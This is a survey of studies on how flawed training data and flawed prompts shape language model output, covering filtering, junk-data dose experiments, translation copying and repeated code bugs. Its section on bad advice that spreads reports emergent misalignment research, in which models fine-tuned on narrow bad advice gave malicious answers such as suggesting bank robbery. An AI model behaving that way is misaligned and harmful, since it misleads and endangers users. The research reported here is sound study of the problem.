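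The same script corrected the data and scored the output, but people also checked the output. Annotators did a blind reading of 100 descriptions from each version of a slightly stronger model, which ranks several drafts and keeps the best. They found 22 missing facts after training on the original data and none after training on the corrected data. The number of slightly awkward sentences also fell, from 14 to 5. The script made only two mistakes on the 400 outputs that the annotators read.

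In a sample of 200 corrected training examples, the script had still got something wrong in nearly a fifth. The model's output had fewer errors than its training data, as expected if the remaining errors were scattered and the model mostly produced the most common pattern. The original omissions were apparently too frequent or too regular to disappear in this way.

Cleaning the data barely helped a second type of model, SC-LSTM, whose error rate fell from 31.51% to 29.37%. Dušek and colleagues think this model could not handle the dataset. If so, the model itself caused most of the errors, and better examples could not remove them.

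### Summaries that add facts

In summarisation datasets, reference summaries often contain facts that are missing from the source. The popular XSum dataset uses the first line of a BBC article as a summary of the rest, but journalists often put facts in that line that they do not repeat. In *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency*, Guo, Clavel and colleagues (2022) scored the summaries in XSum and two other news datasets with three automatic checkers and removed the least consistent ones. They report that models trained on the rest did better on nearly every aspect of quality.

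Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, used human readers throughout. Two final-year medical students read 100 summaries that doctors had written for patients leaving hospital, and marked 286 statements that the accompanying notes did not support. Many of these were probably true, since a doctor may know things that are not in that section of the notes. The researchers removed or replaced the statements by hand, then fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on either the original 100 summaries or the corrected ones.

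On 20 new patients, the average number of unsupported statements per summary fell from 2.60 to 1.55. The summaries were about as long as before and left out about as many key facts, so the drop was not simply due to the model saying less. The model used more medical jargon than before. The students did not know which model had written each summary.

The sample gives only an imprecise estimate of the difference. The number of unsupported statements varied so much between summaries that the difference of 1.05 has a standard error of about 0.7, if the two sets of summaries are treated as independent. Comparing the same patients may make the estimate more precise, but the result is still much less certain than the one for restaurant descriptions. The two students also often disagreed, with both marking only 59% of the statements that either of them marked in the models' summaries.

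*Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022) notes that deleting whole reference summaries tends to make generated summaries more faithful but can make them less informative. Correcting the references avoids this loss of information. According to *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (2024), almost every reference summary of a hospital stay contains something unsupported, so a strict filter would leave almost nothing to train on.

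### Repetition

Faults in the output can also come from training text that has nothing wrong with it. Good writing repeats words and phrases, but a generator can get stuck repeating one phrase. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) sorted the texts in each of five datasets by how often word pairs recurred within a text, split each dataset into six parts with the same number of words, and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. In every dataset, models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output, and they amplified the repetition more than tenfold. The team generated text by always taking the most probable next word, which encourages loops, so the size of the amplification would not carry over to ordinary sampling.

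The six parts surely differed in subject and style as well. Another experiment avoided this problem by training on the whole dataset while randomly hiding repeated phrases from the model's attention, so that the model could not learn to rely on them. The output became substantially less repetitive.

### Toxicity and quality filters in pretraining

The experiments with code, descriptions and summaries each changed the data for a single task. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on differently filtered data, which took much more compute. The models are small and old by current standards.

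For the toxicity filter, they scored every document with Perspective, a Google tool that estimates how likely a text is to be insulting, obscene or threatening, and removed documents above a threshold. They then gave each model harmless prompts, generated 25 continuations per prompt, and calculated how often at least one of them was toxic. They also fine-tuned the models to answer questions and compared their scores with those of a model trained on all the data. These are the results for C4, a large set of web pages:

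| Documents removed | Share of data kept | Harmless prompts with a toxic continuation | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 41.8% | 0 |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | 40.3% | −0.7% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | 34.8% | −1.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | 30.0% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | 19.8% | −2.7% |

When Longpre and colleagues filtered training data for toxicity, the models' toxic output fell with each stricter threshold. This steady pattern across several models is better evidence than a comparison of two models, even though they trained only one model per threshold and used Perspective both to filter the data and to score the output. The models also got worse at answering questions and at recognising toxic text. The decline in question answering may be partly due to having less training data.

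The quality filter had the opposite effects. It used a classifier that Google had built for earlier models and that gives good scores to pages resembling Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Removing the worst 9% of pages raised the question-answering score by 2.5%, and stricter thresholds gave smaller gains. Toxic output increased at all four thresholds, rising from 41.8% to between 44.0% and 46.0% for harmless prompts.

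One possible reason is that toxic text is often well written. Longpre and colleagues found that more toxic documents had higher quality scores. Books scored well on quality but contained a lot of profanity and sex. A filter that removes advertisements and broken pages but keeps such text increases its share of the remaining data. Removing books from the Pile, a second dataset with labelled sources, lowered a combined measure of toxic output by 6.2%, while removing Wikipedia raised it by 4.2%.

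This explanation is hard to reconcile with another model that Longpre and colleagues trained. When they removed the pages with the best quality scores instead of the worst, toxic output also rose, to 44.3% on harmless prompts. Toxic output also didn't rise steadily as the normal filter became stricter, and the mildest threshold gave the highest figure. On prompts about gender, race and religion, the rate of toxic continuations rose from 3.4% without a filter to between 3.8% and 4.3% with one, but they elsewhere report 3.9% for a model trained on the same unfiltered data. With only one training run per filter, a rise of this size could be noise. The evidence that toxicity filters reduce toxic output is therefore much stronger than the evidence that quality filters increase it.

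## Experiments that add bad examples on purpose

Researchers can also start with a clean dataset, add a known fault in increasing amounts, and train a model at each amount. Medical researchers call this a dose-response design. A series of doses shows whether the damage grows steadily, levels off or begins at a threshold, which a comparison of two models can't show. It also makes luck a less likely explanation, because if the fault had no effect, five models would have only a 1 in 120 chance of falling in exact order of dose. And because the researchers added the bad examples themselves, they don't need an analyser to find them.

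The weakness of these experiments is that the added faults may be unlike those in real training data. Random characters are easier to recognise than plausible mistakes, and posts from an abusive forum differ from ordinary web pages in many ways besides toxicity. The largest amounts added can also far exceed what a developer would use.

### Short, popular posts

"Brain rot" is slang for the supposed mental effect of consuming trivial online content. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such content makes language models worse. It used a public collection of one million Twitter posts and defined junk in two ways. Under the first definition, a junk post had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total, while control posts had more than 100 tokens and no reactions. Under the second, GPT-4o-mini labelled conspiracy theories,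 exaggerated claims, clickbait and superficial posts as junk. Its labels matched those of human readers 76% of the time.

The team continued pretraining four existing chat models on 1.22 million tokens of either junk or control posts, then fine-tuned them all on the same 5,000 instructions and answers. They also trained one of the four, Llama 3 8B Instruct, on five mixtures of junk and control posts. The table gives its scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that it answered with step-by-step reasoning, and on RULER, which tests whether a model can find and combine information in a long text.

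| Share of junk | Reasoning (short, popular posts) | Long text (short, popular posts) | Reasoning (poor content) | Long text (poor content) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 76.6 | 93.8 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 77.6 | 93.4 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 93.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 92.9 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 86.2 |

Short, popular posts did more damage as their share of the dataset grew, though a 20% share did hardly any. Posts with poor content did almost no damage until they made up the whole dataset. The original model scored 77.2 on reasoning and 93.9 on long texts. Even training on the control posts, which were long and unpopular, lowered its reasoning score by about 5 points.

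The team then tested length and popularity separately. Selecting junk by popularity alone lowered the reasoning score by 16.6 points relative to the matching control posts, and selecting by shortness alone lowered it by 10.0. On long texts, shortness mattered slightly more, lowering the score by 16.9 points compared with 13.7 for popularity. Shortness also did much more harm on AdvBench, which measures how readily a model follows harmful instructions. Popularity is not a property of the text, so popular posts must differ from ignored ones in some other way, such as subject or tone, but the experiment doesn't show which.

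Part of the loss in reasoning seems to come from copying a style. The junk-trained model gave no reasoning in 84% of its wrong answers on ARC-Challenge. When it had to answer without reasoning, junk training lowered its score by only 4.6 points instead of 14.9. A model trained on very short posts may learn to write very short answers, although this wouldn't explain why the posts' popularity harmed reasoning more than their shortness did.

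Later training on clean data repaired only some of the damage. Xing and colleagues trained the model that had seen only short, popular posts on up to 50,000 instruction examples, with 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. They also tried up to 2.4 million tokens of ordinary web text, which helped less. Junk training had lowered scores by 20 points on reasoning and 23 on long texts. The best repaired models were still 17.3 and 9 points below the original, so they recovered well over half of the loss on long texts but very little of the loss in reasoning. Training on Twitter posts of any kind could account for about 5 points of the reasoning gap. The instruction examples came from the Alpaca dataset, whose mostly short answers may be poorly suited to restoring step-by-step reasoning.

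### Wrong answers in fine-tuning

In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 questions and answers about code, finance, health or law, varying the share of wrong answers from 10% to 90%. A judge model then rated the fine-tuned models' answers to 100 new questions on the same subject. The table shows how many answers it rated poor or dangerous when the training errors were obvious.

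| Wrong answers in training | Code | Finance | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 75% | 29 | 57 | 55 | 41 |
| 90% | 49 | 84 | 75 | 90 |

In Ouyang and colleagues' experiments, models trained on data with 10% wrong answers gave no more bad answers than the original GPT-4o. Clear harm began at about 50%. These results don't support the claim in their conclusion that 10% wrong data is enough to cause a dramatic drop in performance and safety.

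One score did fall even at the lowest share of wrong answers. The judge rated 89 of the original model's finance answers "excellent", but only 16 after fine-tuning with 10% wrong answers and 17 with 50%. Fine-tuning itself is a more likely cause than the wrong answers, since five times as many of them didn't lower the score further. The training answers may, for example, have been plainer than GPT-4o's own. A model fine-tuned on entirely correct answers would have settled the question, but the team didn't train one.

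The damage may rise so steeply above 50% because Ouyang and colleagues generated text at a temperature of 0, which favours the majority answer and so hides a minority of wrong ones. Sampling at a temperature of 1 could have revealed errors at much lower proportions of bad examples.

Subtle errors seemed to do less harm than obvious ones. When 75% of the legal answers in the training data were wrong, the judge model rated 10 of the trained model's answers poor or dangerous if the training errors were subtle, and 41 if they were obvious. But a judge model is more likely to miss a subtle error, so the real difference may be smaller.

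### Bad advice that spreads

A model trained on wrong answers about one subject can start to behave badly on others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of bad advice about a single subject, such as health or car maintenance, or on insecure code. They tested the resulting models with 44 mostly unrelated prompts. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Models trained on correct advice did not give malicious answers.

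To find out why, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activations into many separate features. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed such answers.

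One suggested explanation is that during pretraining the model learns to write in the voice of many kinds of character, some of them malicious. Fine-tuning on bad advice can reduce the loss by making a malicious character more likely, which also brings out that character's other habits. In terms of Bayes' rule, the training raises the prior odds that the author is malicious, whereas learning one false fact about cars would only change the answers about cars.

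Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and incorrect examples while keeping the total at 6,000. Malicious answers appeared once 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but with programming examples they appeared only once 75% were insecure code. The toxic persona feature was already more active when 5% of the examples were incorrect, although the tests found no malicious answers at that level.

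Ouyang and colleagues ran a similar test on their finance models. With obviously wrong training answers, the share of harmful responses to unrelated questions was 22.5% at a dose of 90%, 9.5% at 75% and zero at 50% or below. Their code models gave no harmful responses at any dose. (Their published table for health repeats the finance figures exactly, so it is probably a mistake.)

These thresholds differ partly because the studies measured different things. A finance test counts a wrong answer about tax as a fault, but a test for malice detects bad behaviour only after it has spread to other subjects. The tests for malice also vary. Wang and colleagues used a stricter grader than the original work on emergent misalignment, and Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the measured rates depend on the questions, the judge and the cut-off. A small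 test can also miss rare behaviour, because a model that gives no bad answers to 100 questions could still have a true rate of up to about 3%.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that the subject of the bad advice affected misalignment much more than adding ordinary conversations to the training set, which reduced it only slightly. In both threshold experiments, a higher share of bad examples also meant a larger number of them, so the experiments can't separate the effect of share from the effect of number. In the one model tested in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more topics strengthened the effect. For these reasons, 25% or 50% may not be a safe limit for another dataset.

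Wang and colleagues found that the misalignment was easy to reverse. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on secure code removed practically all of its malicious answers after 120 or 200 examples (the paper gives both figures). Correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving misalignment at 0.5% after a similar amount of training. But the model retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

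*On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026) describes a similar pattern in harmful models diluted by merging them with harmless ones. At one level of dilution, a model trained on bad medical advice kept 37% of its bad medical behaviour but only 10% of its broader misbehaviour. A developer who tests such a model only on questions unrelated to medicine could conclude that it is fine.

Malicious behaviour can also survive in particular contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes GPT-4o models fine-tuned on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations. When a standing instruction made the test resemble a coding task, models trained on more insecure code gave more misaligned answers. The average rate rose steadily, but on some questions the rate peaked at a medium amount of insecure code and then fell.

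### Random text

In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) added sequences of random tokens to the 8 billion tokens of web text they used to train small GPT-2 models. When noise made up 5% of the data, the loss on clean text rose by 0.2%, for example from 3.000 to 3.006. With 20% noise, it rose by about 1%. Part of the increase came from training on fewer tokens of clean text in the same number of steps.

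Their explanation starts from the assumption that random and ordinary text never begin the same way. Let $\alpha$ be the share of noise, $P^c$ the distribution of clean text and $P^n$ that of noise. After a beginning $x$, the probability of the next token $w$ in the mixed data is

$$P^m(w\mid x)=\frac{(1-\alpha)\,P^c(x,w)+\alpha\,P^n(x,w)}{(1-\alpha)\,P^c(x)+\alpha\,P^n(x)}$$

If $x$ never occurs in noise, both terms with $P^n$ are zero and $(1-\alpha)$ cancels, leaving $P^c(w\mid x)$. A perfectly fitted model would therefore predict clean text equally well with any amount of noise below 100%. A real model has limited capacity and training time, so noise may make its predictions slightly worse. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto also found little harm when they added shuffled words and random strings to pretraining data.

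Ru and colleagues also tested how well the models' internal features worked for classifying texts. A simple classifier averaged 71.2% accuracy without noise and 71.3% with 20% noise. A different kind of noise, which used a narrower range of tokens, raised the loss less but lowered accuracy to 69.8%. With a slightly more flexible classifier, the drop disappeared.

None of these tests measured generated text. A well-fitted model trained on data that is 20% noise would start its output with noise about one time in five when given no prompt, but it should almost never do so after a normal prompt.

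### Facts that crowd out other facts

Bad data can do harm even when the model doesn't reproduce it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained small models on biographies of invented people to estimate how many bits of information each model had stored. After seeing each fact 100 times, a model could store about one bit per parameter.

In the next experiment, useful biographies made up one eighth of the training data, and the rest were biographies drawn from a set of 100 million other people. These junk biographies had nothing wrong with them, but each person appeared so rarely that the model could learn almost nothing about them. The model was still trained on every useful fact 100 times, yet it stored up to 20 times less information from the useful biographies than a model trained without junk. With longer training, at 1,000 repetitions of each useful fact, it stored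 only 1.3 times less than a model trained on the facts 100 times without junk.

Filling the same seven eighths with biographies of only 1,000 people did no harm. So repetitive junk, which a quality filter would probably remove first, was much less damaging than a huge variety of useless facts. Putting a special token in front of every useful biography reduced the 20-fold loss to a 2-fold one. Without the token, useful and useless biographies looked alike, and nothing in the text indicated which facts would come up again.

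### Toxic text that made correction easier

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, pretrained models of about one billion parameters on C4, a set of filtered web pages. They added posts from the forum 4chan in different proportions, up to 25% of the data, and trained two models at each proportion. The amount of C4 stayed the same, so the toxic text did not replace any clean text.

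They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. One was to prompt the models for respectful text. Another, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), fine-tunes a model on pairs of better and worse responses. A third, steering, shifts some of the model's internal activations away from toxicity as it generates text. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about groups such as ethnic minorities.

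| Correction | Trained on C4 only | Trained with 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without correction, the model copied its data, as expected, and became more toxic. With any of these corrections, it was less toxic than the model trained on C4 alone. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions made much less difference, with a score of 37.6 against 39.3.

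Li and colleagues argue that a model must be trained on enough toxic text to represent toxicity separately from other concepts. If the representations overlap, removing toxicity also damages other abilities. Their evidence is that simple classifiers reading the models' internal activations recognised toxic text about one percentage point more accurately when the training data included 4chan. The side effects of steering give the argument more mixed support. Weak steering barely affected how well either model predicted ordinary text, but strong steering harmed the model trained with 4chan more, raising its loss to 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the model trained without it.

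The benefit peaked at about 10% toxic text. Beyond that, toxicity after steering began to rise again, which a comparison of only 0% and 25% would not have shown. The result also fits Longpre and colleagues' finding that models trained on data with toxic pages filtered out wrote less toxic text but were worse at recognising it. For a developer who releases a pretrained model without further training, the added toxic text would only do harm.

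### Untranslated sentences

Some of the strongest evidence of copying comes from older translation systems, which learn from pairs of sentences. Pairs collected from the web often contain mistakes. In *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, Khayrallah and Koehn (2018) trained a German-to-English system on data to which they had added pairs whose "English" side was a copy of the German sentence. They measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

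The translation system scored 27.2 when trained on clean data. Adding untranslated pairs equal to 5% of the clean data reduced the score to 17.6, and adding 20% reduced it to 5.6. At 20%, the untranslated pairs made up only a sixth of all training pairs, but 60% of the system's output sentences were exact copies of the German input. An older type of system, which translates using tables of phrases, produced at most one such copy.

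Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, explain how a small share of copied sentences in the training data can lead a model to copy its input instead of translating it. Translation systems typically use beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial sentences at each step and then picks the best complete one. At the first word, their model gave copying about the same probability as its rate in the training data. But after a few copied words, the model gave further copying a probability close to 1. The whole copy therefore ended up with a higher probability than any single translation.

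The effect depends on a sentence having many possible translations. Suppose that 1% of the training pairs are copies and that a sentence has 120 equally good translations. Each translation has a probability of 0.99/120, or about 0.8%, so the copy, at 1%, is the most probable single output even though the good translations together have 99% of the probability. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) puts the threshold at about 100 translations.

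A more thorough search makes the output worse in this case. When Ott and colleagues added 1% copies to a clean dataset, output quality fell by 3.3 BLEU with a beam of 20 candidates. With 10% copies, scores more than halved for every method except the simplest, which keeps only one candidate. *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) describes a method that draws many samples and picks the one most similar to the others. With about 10% copies in the training data, beam search produced around 50% copies and this method fewer than 10%. Both methods used the same training data, so the way the system chose its output caused much of the excess copying.

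Khayrallah and Koehn also compared their artificial faults with a real web crawl. Adding as much raw crawl as clean data lowered the score by 9.9 points. In a sample of 200 sentence pairs from the crawl, 41% were mismatched and 4% were untranslated. The crawl therefore added untranslated pairs equal to about 4% of the clean data, close to the 5% that lowered the score by 9.6 points when added alone. Adding as much mismatched data as clean data lowered it by only 1.9 points. The few untranslated pairs may therefore have caused most of the damage, although the 4% figure is based on only eight pairs.

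### Which faults models copy, ignore or spread

Khayrallah and Koehn tested several other kinds of faulty training pairs on the same system. The table shows the change in BLEU when there were as many faulty pairs as clean ones.

| Fault in the added pairs | Change in BLEU |
|---|---|
| German left untranslated on the English side | −24.0 |
| French on the English side | −2.2 |
| Sentences paired with the wrong translation | −1.9 |
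| Shuffled words on the German side | −1.7 |
| Shuffled words on the English side | −1.1 |
| French on the German side | −0.4 |
| English on both sides | −0.3 |

A model is most likely to copy a fault when the fault is consistent and nothing in the input signals it. The untranslated pairs all left the German sentence unchanged, and those sentences came from the same sources as the correctly translated ones, so the input didn't indicate whether a translation would follow. The same applies to a false answer that most of the training examples share.

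Bad examples have little effect on a model's output when the context distinguishes them from good ones. Random tokens are one example, and French translations are another. When half of the target sentences in the training data were in French, only 6.7% of the system's output was. Khayrallah and Koehn attribute this to the French pairs coming from text on different subjects, so that German sentences like those in the test usually had English translations.

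Inconsistent faults also do little damage when the program picks the most probable output. Each shuffled sentence has its own random order and each mismatched pair has its own wrong translation, so no single error is common enough to become more probable than the right answer. Such faults can still waste training time, as the useless biographies did.

Faults seem to spread to other subjects when they suggest something general about the writer. Bad medical advice is typical of a careless or malicious person, and a model that learns to write like that person may give bad answers on other subjects too. Short posts could have a milder general effect by teaching a model to leave out its reasoning. This pattern of spreading is the least certain of these patterns, because training on the same wrong answers can produce broad malice in one test and none in another.

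## Observations of models given flawed prompts

Researchers can also look for signs of imitation in a model without retraining it. Flaws cluster in real text. A programmer who has made one careless mistake in a file, for example, has probably made others. A model that has learned this pattern should write worse code after careless code than after careful code. Testing for this takes little compute and works on commercial models whose training data are secret. But a model may also write worse code after a flawed prompt because the flaws confuse it, or because it tends to repeat whatever it has just read.

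### Buggy examples before a new task

OpenAI ran an early version of this test on Codex, a family of models trained on public Python code. For *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) wrote subtly wrong solutions to 30 HumanEval problems. These programs usually ran without crashing but gave wrong answers, for example because of a single mistyped character. Codex then had to solve 158 problems, each placed after three correct solutions to other problems, three buggy ones, or none. It could have ignored the buggy code without doing any worse.

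Codex wrote fewer correct programs after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap was wider for larger models. Chen and colleagues plotted the pass rates but did not give the numbers. Telling Codex to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. Codex also did worse with no examples than with correct ones. That fits the Bayes account, since a problem without examples gives no evidence of the programmer's skill, but correct examples may instead have helped by making the task clearer.

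*Inverse Scaling* (2023) attributes the result to imitation, because buggy code in the training data is probably followed by more buggy code. It also notes that larger models still wrote correct programs more often than smaller ones after buggy examples. The wider gap may therefore mean only that larger models started from higher scores, since a model that solves 5% of the problems can't drop by more than 5 points.

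Chen and colleagues considered whether the buggy examples had merely confused Codex. They thought this unlikely because they had chosen bugs of a kind common on GitHub. But a pass rate doesn't show what went wrong in the failed programs, so it can't show whether Codex was confused.

A later experiment shows that pass rates can be misleading. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) cut correct solutions off partway, reversed one operator in the part they kept (changing a plus to a minus, for example), and had models finish the program. The pass rate of CodeGen, an open model with 2 billion parameters, fell from 54.9% to 3.1%, compared with 9.3% when it was given no partial solution. Dinh and colleagues read the failed programs and found that in 90% of cases the model had written its usual ending, as if the operator were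 still correct. It had failed by reacting too little to the bug rather than by imitating it.

### Errors already in the file

It is more informative to check whether the same type of error appears in both the prompt and the output. Ding, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *A Static Evaluation of Code Completion by Large Language Models*, did this with 100,000 Python functions from GitHub projects that were newer than CodeGen's training data. The model saw the file up to the start of a function and wrote the rest of the function ten times. Pyflakes, a program that finds errors without running the code, then checked the file with and without the model's part. For each type of error $e$, Ding and colleagues compared how often it appeared in the model's code $x$ when the preceding context $c$ did and did not contain it:

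$$\text{ratio} = \frac{P(e\in x \mid e\in c)}{P(e\in x\mid e\notin c)}$$

These are the results for the 2-billion-parameter model. The first column of figures is calculated from the published rates and ratios.

| Type of error | Rate without it in the context | Rate with it in the context | Ratio | Share of output errors with the same type in the context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefined name | 3.4% | 26.3% | 7.8 | 26% |
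| Unused variable | 1.7% | 14.1% | 8.5 | 9% |
| Name redefined before any use | 0.12% | 2.4% | 21 | 22% |
| Local variable used before it has a value | 0.06% | 7.0% | 109 | 1% |
| Formatted string with nothing to format | 0.10% | 20.6% | 216 | 35% |

The ratios are largest for errors that the model otherwise almost never made. Undefined names have a far smaller ratio than faulty formatted strings, but they rose slightly more in percentage points.

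Depending on the type, between 65% and 99% of the errors in the model's code appeared when the prompt had no error of that type. Cleaning up a file before asking a model to continue it would therefore prevent only a minority of errors.

The ratios probably overstate the effect of the context, because the errors were already in the files Ding and colleagues used, and files with an error differ in other ways from files without one. For instance, some programs use names that another program supplies when they run, and Pyflakes would flag such a name both in the context and in a correct completion. The original programmers' versions of the same functions could serve as a baseline, but Ding and colleagues give the ratios only for the models' code.

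### Earlier mistakes in a conversation

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by planting the errors themselves. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as the words came up one at a time. They then replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which a chosen share of the totals was wrong. They counted an answer as correct if the model had added the new number properly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old mistake could not by itself cause a later answer to be marked wrong.

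With a fully correct history, the models were less accurate at the 100th word than at the first, which Sinha and colleagues attributed to the length of the conversation. Accuracy at the 100th word fell further as they inserted more wrong totals. Larger models were no less affected, but "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, were not affected. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the effect comes from training models to predict the most likely next token, since a record full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

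In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) planted wrong answers in more ordinary tasks. In one condition, the user suggested a wrong answer along with the question. In the other, the conversation already contained the same question and an uncorrected wrong answer from the model, repeated up to five times in most tests. For coding and mathematics, the planted answer was usually the model's most common mistake.

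They ran both conditions on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The average loss of accuracy was similar on both tasks:

| Task | After the model's own wrong answers | After a user's wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 36% | 45% |
| Mathematics (spatial problems) | 37% | 39% |

The tests were small, with 50 coding problems per model and 43 in mathematics. The coding tests used only problems that the model had failed on its first try, so the loss on typical problems could be different. On six multiple-choice tests, the loss in three small open models grew from 10–42% after one earlier mistake to 24–62% after five.

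Gemini 2.5 Pro also lost accuracy in mathematics, even though it reasons before it answers. This seems to conflict with the finding that thinking models were immune, but differences between the tasks may explain it. In the running-total task, an old mistake had no bearing on the next sum, whereas Nam and colleagues inserted a wrong answer to the same question the model had to solve.

Researchers also checked whether the models repeated the planted answer or simply made more mistakes in general. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions, they planted a randomly chosen wrong option. If the planted option had no effect on a model's errors, about a third of them would match it by chance. After ten repetitions, between 75% and 99% of the wrong answers from seven open models matched. After a single wrong suggestion from a user, the range was 35% to 89%, so at least one model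 (Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters) hardly copied the user.

Nam and colleagues then tried to fix the problem by training three of the open models further. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, with either ordinary questions or questions that came with planted mistakes. The table shows average accuracy over the three models and six tests, calculated from the published averages.

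| Mistake in the test prompt | Before training | After ordinary training | After training with planted mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three earlier wrong answers | 37% | 41% | 56% |
| A user's wrong suggestion | 33% | 33% | 52% |

The gains were uneven. Qwen3 4B, the strongest of the three models, improved by about 20 points on questions about people's thoughts and motives but not at all on science and general knowledge. The training also did not reliably help models correct mistakes they had actually made over several attempts. Nam and colleagues suggest that a model may learn to ignore a wrong answer without getting better at finding the right one.

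### Old bugs reproduced word for word

Models can also reproduce known bugs when the prompt has no visible flaw. *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 16,899 faulty statements from Java projects, each of which was later corrected. Each prompt contained only the code before the statement, which was the same in the buggy and corrected versions. The largest Codex model wrote the original bug 4,452 times, the fix 2,267 times, and code that matched neither in the remaining cases.

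Jesse and colleagues tested only places where a person had already made a mistake, and a model that had never seen the project could make the same one. Their result therefore doesn't show that Codex wrote twice as much buggy code as correct code in general. Larger models did better within the two families of open models. In the CodeGen family, the ratio of bugs to fixes fell from 1.94 in the smallest model to 1.30 in the largest.

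The bugs that Codex reproduced had lasted through a median of 265 changes to the project before developers fixed them, compared with 106 for the bugs where Codex wrote the fix. This would fit with copying, because a long-lived bug has more time to spread into copies of a project, and so into training data. But a bug may also last because it looks right, in which case a model could produce it without copying.

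Jesse and colleagues also tried adding a machine-written comment to the prompt. For the largest Codex model, a comment based on the corrected code reduced the ratio from 1.96 to 1.03, though that comment may reveal part of the answer. A comment based on the buggy code reduced it to about 1.56. In the open models, the comment based on the buggy code made the ratio 13% to 19% worse, as one would expect if they followed the flawed prompt.

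*LLMs are Bug Replicators* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports stronger signs of memorisation. For each of 546 bugs from Defects4J, a well-known public collection, the researchers had each model write the line where the bug had been. GPT-4o reproduced the old bug exactly 152 times and the fix exactly 151 times. DeepSeek-R1, a thinking model, reproduced the bug exactly 65 times and the fix exactly 76 times.

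Guo and colleagues also counted lines that resembled the old bug more than the fix. Of all GPT-4o's buggy lines, 83% were exact copies. (The paper gives an average of 44% across seven models, but its published counts work out at about 40%.) They then repeated the test with bugs from 2021 to 2023, which were less likely to be in the training data:

| Model | Exact copies among buggy lines, Defects4J | Exact copies among buggy lines, newer bugs |
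|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% (152 of 184) | 21% (117 of 567) |
| Gemma 7B | 15% (18 of 120) | 19% (112 of 577) |

GPT-4o's share fell on the newer bugs but Gemma's did not, which suggests that the newer bugs were not just harder to guess word for word. GPT-4o had probably memorised much of Defects4J, including both the buggy and fixed versions of many lines. Guo and colleagues could not check this against GPT-4o's training data.

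### Learned habits and general copying

Models can copy errors unlike any in their training data. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models lists of labelled examples in which every label was wrong in a consistent way. Vegetables, for example, might be labelled "sport". After 40 such examples, the accuracy of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, was 28 points lower than after 40 correct ones. The model increasingly chose the particular wrong label that fit the pattern, rather than just becoming confused.

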